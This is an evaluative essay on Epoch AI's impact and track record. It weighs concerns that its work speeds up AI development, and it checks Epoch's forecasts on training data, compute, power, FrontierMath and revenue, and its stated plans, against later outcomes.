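A testimonial can be accurate even if the use it describes did no good. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of its projects may advance AI development. A hard benchmark gives developers a target, and research on scaling can help them decide where to spend. Epoch's clients include the investors Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater, who might put more money into AI because of what they learn.

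The objection became more concrete when Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, left with three other employees to start Mechanize. The company's other founders, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, had argued in one of Epoch's most popular newsletter issues of 2025 that most of AI's value will come from automating tasks across the economy rather than from speeding up research. That argument is close to a business case for Mechanize. Donors who wanted to reduce the risks of AI had helped pay for the expertise these people took with them. Epoch AI regards such departures as natural in an organisation with diverse views, and may negotiate a fair price when former staff want to make money from work they did there.

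Sevilla's broader reply is that better-informed people make better decisions on average. This is plausible when people want roughly the same thing and make mistakes because they lack information, but less convincing when they are rivals, because accurate news that a competitor is catching up can make both sides hurry.

The regrantor on Manifund thought this risk was fairly small. So many people already believed AI was important that Epoch would not draw many more into a race, and the leading companies already knew most of what it publishes. Good data can also calm the side that is ahead. In the late 1950s, American politicians worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was ahead.

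Epoch's data on chip clusters could reassure governments or push them to compete. Haag's chart for the Federal Reserve, which shows the United States far ahead of China, might reassure an American official. Fox and colleagues used the same database to warn that Germany was falling behind, and offered a strategy that would add another competitor by having Germany train its own frontier models.

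## Forecasts and plans checked against what happened

Some of Epoch AI's forecasts are now old enough to check, but none of its four impact reports scores an earlier forecast or has a section on mistakes or lessons. The closest is a line in the report for 2023, where Epoch said it had introduced a more thorough review process and more contact with outside experts. To check the forecasts, readers have to look up each one and compare it with later data, much of which also comes from Epoch.

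### How to score a forecast

Forecasters often give a range, such as a 90% chance that something happens between 2023 and 2025. These forecasts can be scored by counting how many of the ranges contained the outcome. If a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches results, about eighteen out of twenty 90% ranges should contain the outcome. A single miss shows little, and anyone can avoid misses by giving uselessly wide ranges.

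The Brier score is the usual measure for forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In a survey that Epoch AI helped analyse, participants estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for AI in several areas during 2025. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for AI acting autonomously. OpenAI raised the level in all three areas. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.49 and about 0.12, which average 0.26. That is slightly worse than always answering 50%, mostly because of the 30% forecast. Three questions are too few to judge how accurate the participants are.

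Epoch's own forecasts are harder to score. Many concern 2030 or later, and many are conditional, describing what will happen if a trend continues or what companies could do if they paid for it. If the trend breaks, the forecast doesn't apply, so it can't be counted as wrong. Some forecasts are about things nobody can observe directly, such as the date when AI developers will have used all the good text in the world.

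### When the text runs out

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) contains what is probably Epoch's best-known forecast. The paper compared the growth of training datasets with the amount of text available. It projected that if datasets kept growing at their historical rate, developers would exhaust high-quality text around mid-2024, with a 90% range from mid-2023 to late 2025. A second projection, based on expected computing power, gave early 2024, with a range ending in spring 2025.

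Two years later, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* moved the date to 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. Both 2022 ranges end before the new one begins, so both missed if the new one is right. Because they shared most of their assumptions, the two misses would count as little more than one.

Epoch AI gave two reasons for the change. In 2022 it had assumed that good text was about half web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, for a total of roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Later research found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Other researchers found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Together these changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between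 100 and 250 trillion, still below the new estimate of 300 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues had called their assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that nobody would find a much more efficient way to use data. They also mentioned that developers might learn to extract good text from poor sources, which is close to what happened. But their 90% ranges covered only uncertainty within the model and left out the chance that the model was wrong, which turned out to be the larger uncertainty.

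They also estimated, after polling some of Epoch's staff, only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. This is the more useful forecast for planning, and nothing so far contradicts it.

*Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reports that the 2024 date was still making headlines in April 2024, through Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on AI. The study's leader told Quach that companies wouldn't really feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade. Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter* quotes the newer range of 2026 to 2032 from a later edition, so the correction did eventually reach readers.

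Epoch AI is now less concerned about running out of data. *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, concludes that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that data overall won't, because developers can also use images, video and AI-generated text. Epoch doesn't regard the question as closed, though. In January 2026 it was seeking a funder for projects that included a study of whether scarce data will hold back AI.

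A donor who read only the impact reports would have missed nearly all of this. In the report for 2023, Epoch AI listed the original paper among those that had received significant attention. A year later, it listed the revised paper as a notable output without mentioning that the revision had moved the date by four years.

### Chips and power for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examines whether electricity, chips, data or delays in training will stop AI models from growing. Epoch concluded that by 2030 a developer could probably train a model with 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used. It expected electricity to become the limit first, followed by chips.

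Chip production appears on track so far. Epoch AI expected manufacturers to make enough chips to provide the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100s for training, with a range of 20 to 400 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that new computing capacity worldwide had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If Broadcom's shipments grew at that rate, they would rise from 8 million a year now to 125 million a year by late 2029. Only part of that would go to training, but other companies also make chips.

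The growth rate forecast in *AI in 2030* has also held up for its first year. Epoch AI expected total installed capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, and in November 2026 it measured growth of 2.6-fold over a year.

There is less evidence for checking the electricity forecast. Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that had needed 27 megawatts to train. A model in 2030 would take 5,000 times as many operations, but Epoch AI thought that more efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The resulting estimate was about 6 gigawatts. A year later Epoch AI raised it to about 10 gigawatts and acknowledged that arranging more than a few gigawatts by 2030 might be impossible. It still thought companies would probably get round the problem, for instance by spreading one training run over several sites.

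In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that AI data centre capacity in North America would grow 47% a year, from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 by 2030. At that rate, it would have reached 5 gigawatts in spring 2025. The one early figure available for comparison comes from Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, which estimates capacity in the United States at 5 gigawatts that year. The forecast is on track so far, but the difficult part is still to come.

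The main forecast may be hard to judge even in 2030. Epoch AI said such a large training run would be feasible if somebody was willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. If nobody has done one by then, Epoch could reasonably say that companies chose not to.

### FrontierMath's hardest problems

For its FrontierMath project, Epoch AI asked three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and an expert on the International Mathematical Olympiad to assess the hardest problems. They expected AI to need several years to solve them. Epoch later cited the experts' forecast in its report for 2024 to show how demanding the benchmark was.

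AI needed about a year and a half. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. Epoch AI reported that by January 2026, AI models had together solved 17 of the 48 it kept private. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a digital agency, gives a June score of 88% for a single model, Claude Fable 5, which works out to 36 of the 41 private problems left by then.

FrontierMath had fewer problems because many had turned out to be faulty. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total was higher after people checked the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

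The corrections explain only part of the jump in scores. Epoch corrected 12 problems in Tier 4. Even if the January models would have solved all 12 in their correct form, they would have solved at most 29 of 41 between them, while Fable 5 alone solved 36.

An error rate of 42% is very high for a benchmark that was supposed to stand out for its quality. Epoch AI's 2025 report said that a panel of experts had tested and approved most of the Tier 4 problems, yet 19 of the 50 needed correcting or removing. But Epoch did the audit itself and published the result, and it has kept the old version on its website. Digital Applied found that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Comparisons between models were therefore mostly sound, but the absolute scores had understated AI's mathematical ability.

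### A record above the trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a more recent test. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. The score was higher than Epoch would have predicted from the trend in reasoning models before Astra. Bogaart and colleagues suggested that AI might be speeding up its own development, but warned that the score was only one data point.

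A few days earlier, Epoch had changed how it calculates the index. The new method is Bayesian, meaning it combines prior assumptions with the test results to produce a probability for every possible score. Epoch can now say, for example, that Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

Bogaart and colleagues reported that changing the measure moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. That is too little to explain a five-point lead, even if the timing, in the same week as a record result, could look suspicious. The trend is a weaker forecast than the ones above, because they didn't say how far Fable 5.2 exceeded it or how large a gap would be surprising.

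### What 421 outsiders expected

Epoch has published one careful comparison of forecasts with results, but the forecasts were other people's. AI Digest, a website that explains AI, asked its readers at the start of 2025 how the year would go, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI then analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Participants were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. (Ajeya Cotra, who came third, sits on Epoch's board.)

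| Question for the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
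| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was very close to the actual score of 40.7%, but that score came from the version with all the faulty problems, so forecasters probably underestimated AI's mathematical ability.

Epoch AI tried to work out what went wrong by reading the explanations that some participants had given. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, but that explains only a small part of the error. Starting from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, people who expected revenue to grow two- or threefold would still have forecast $19 billion at most, but it actually grew 4.8-fold.

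Epoch AI seems to have underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow. In September 2025, it based its outlook for AI investment on revenue tripling every year. At that rate, revenue would grow from $30.4 billion at the end of 2025 to about $70 billion by October 2026. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic at $65 billion and OpenAI at $40 billion that month, a total of $105 billion even without xAI. The error doesn't weaken Epoch's main argument, since faster revenue growth makes further investment easier to justify.

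### Plans and results

Plans are easier to check than forecasts because Epoch states its plans in each impact report and describes what it did in the following one.

| Plan | Report | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 to 30 research outputs in 2024 | 2023 | 20 major releases, or 34 with Data Insights |
| Release a model of AI and economic growth in 2024 | 2023 | released in 2025 |
| Build a database of innovations in machine learning | 2023 | absent from both later reports |
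| 27 full-time staff by the end of 2025, if fundraising succeeded | 2024 | 21 |
| Collect data on AI chip clusters; develop a capability score | 2024 | both released in 2025 |
| Publish reviews of benchmarks in 2026 | 2025 | launched by October 2026 |

Epoch met its 2024 output target only if Data Insights count. It set the target before it had started publishing them regularly, so the fairer comparison is probably with its 20 major releases, which fall short of the target.

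The growth model was Epoch AI's top research goal in its report for 2023, and it planned to release the model within a year, along with workshops for economists. In the next report, Epoch AI described the model as in development and didn't mention the missed date. It released the model in 2025 under the name GATE. Epoch AI calls GATE the most complete model of its kind, but says its predictions won't be realistic until someone fits it to real-world data. GATE is therefore not yet the standard tool for governments that Epoch AI had hoped for.

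The staff target depended on funding, which Epoch doesn't seem to have lacked. It had asked for up to $10 million over two years and raised $10.3 million in 2025 alone, though that total includes payments from clients and probably some funding it already expected. Epoch didn't explain the difference between 21 and 27 staff in the report, but departures to Mechanize would account for part of it.

None of these misses is serious. A research group that always met its targets would probably be setting them too low, and dropping a database to work on something more useful can be the right decision. But without an explanation, a donor can't tell a sensible change of plan from a project that failed.

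### Scorecards and mistakes pages

Epoch corrects its errors, but mostly in places where a donor is unlikely to look. The 2024 paper on data has a section comparing its results with the old ones. Epoch's benchmark pages have changelogs with some very detailed entries. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how Epoch found a mistake in one problem, gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and adjusted their scores. Epoch has also started auditing benchmarks more widely, in a project called Benchmark Reviews.

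Other organisations put this kind of information in one place. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its authors grade them publicly a year later. Of the 69 they have graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. They never edit the original wording, and they give a reason for every verdict. The most common fault they found was bad timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that within a year somebody would spend over $1 billion on training one model, but this took longer.

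A hit rate of 48% is hard to interpret, though, because the authors choose the questions, grade their own answers, and could easily raise the rate by making safer predictions. They also give no probabilities, so nobody can check whether they are overconfident. Epoch usually gives ranges or probabilities, so a scorecard for its forecasts could test whether it is overconfident.

The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to animals and to AI, keeps a page of its mistakes, inspired by similar pages at the charity evaluators GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators. Some entries matter to anyone who uses its research. In 2019, for instance, it published estimates of factory farming that undercounted egg-laying hens and swapped two variables for fish. Other entries are about payroll software or the title of a talk. In April 2025 the newest entries were still for 2022, so the page had apparently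 not been kept up to date.

### Measuring instead of predicting

Epoch could reply that forecasts are a fairly small part of its work. It mostly measures things, and other people use its measurements to check whose forecasts were right.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain and with evolution. Cotra's median date was in the 2050s, and a later version by Tom Davidson moved it to 2043. Cotra and Davidson both assumed that effective compute (computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) would grow about 3.6-fold a year.

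John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch's data in 2025. Computing power had grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithms had become 3 times as efficient each year, so effective compute was growing about 10.7-fold a year. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, and Epoch's data made it possible to identify that assumption as wrong. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

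This is a good defence of Epoch's databases, which are most useful when they show that an influential forecast was wrong. It's less convincing for the study of training data, where Epoch published a date and later changed it.

Measurements can also change. Epoch earlier estimated that algorithms improved twofold each year rather than threefold, and the British government used that estimate in 2023. The older figure implies that effective compute grew about 7-fold a year. By that measure, Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts would still have been far too low, but Crox's date would presumably have been later than 2030.
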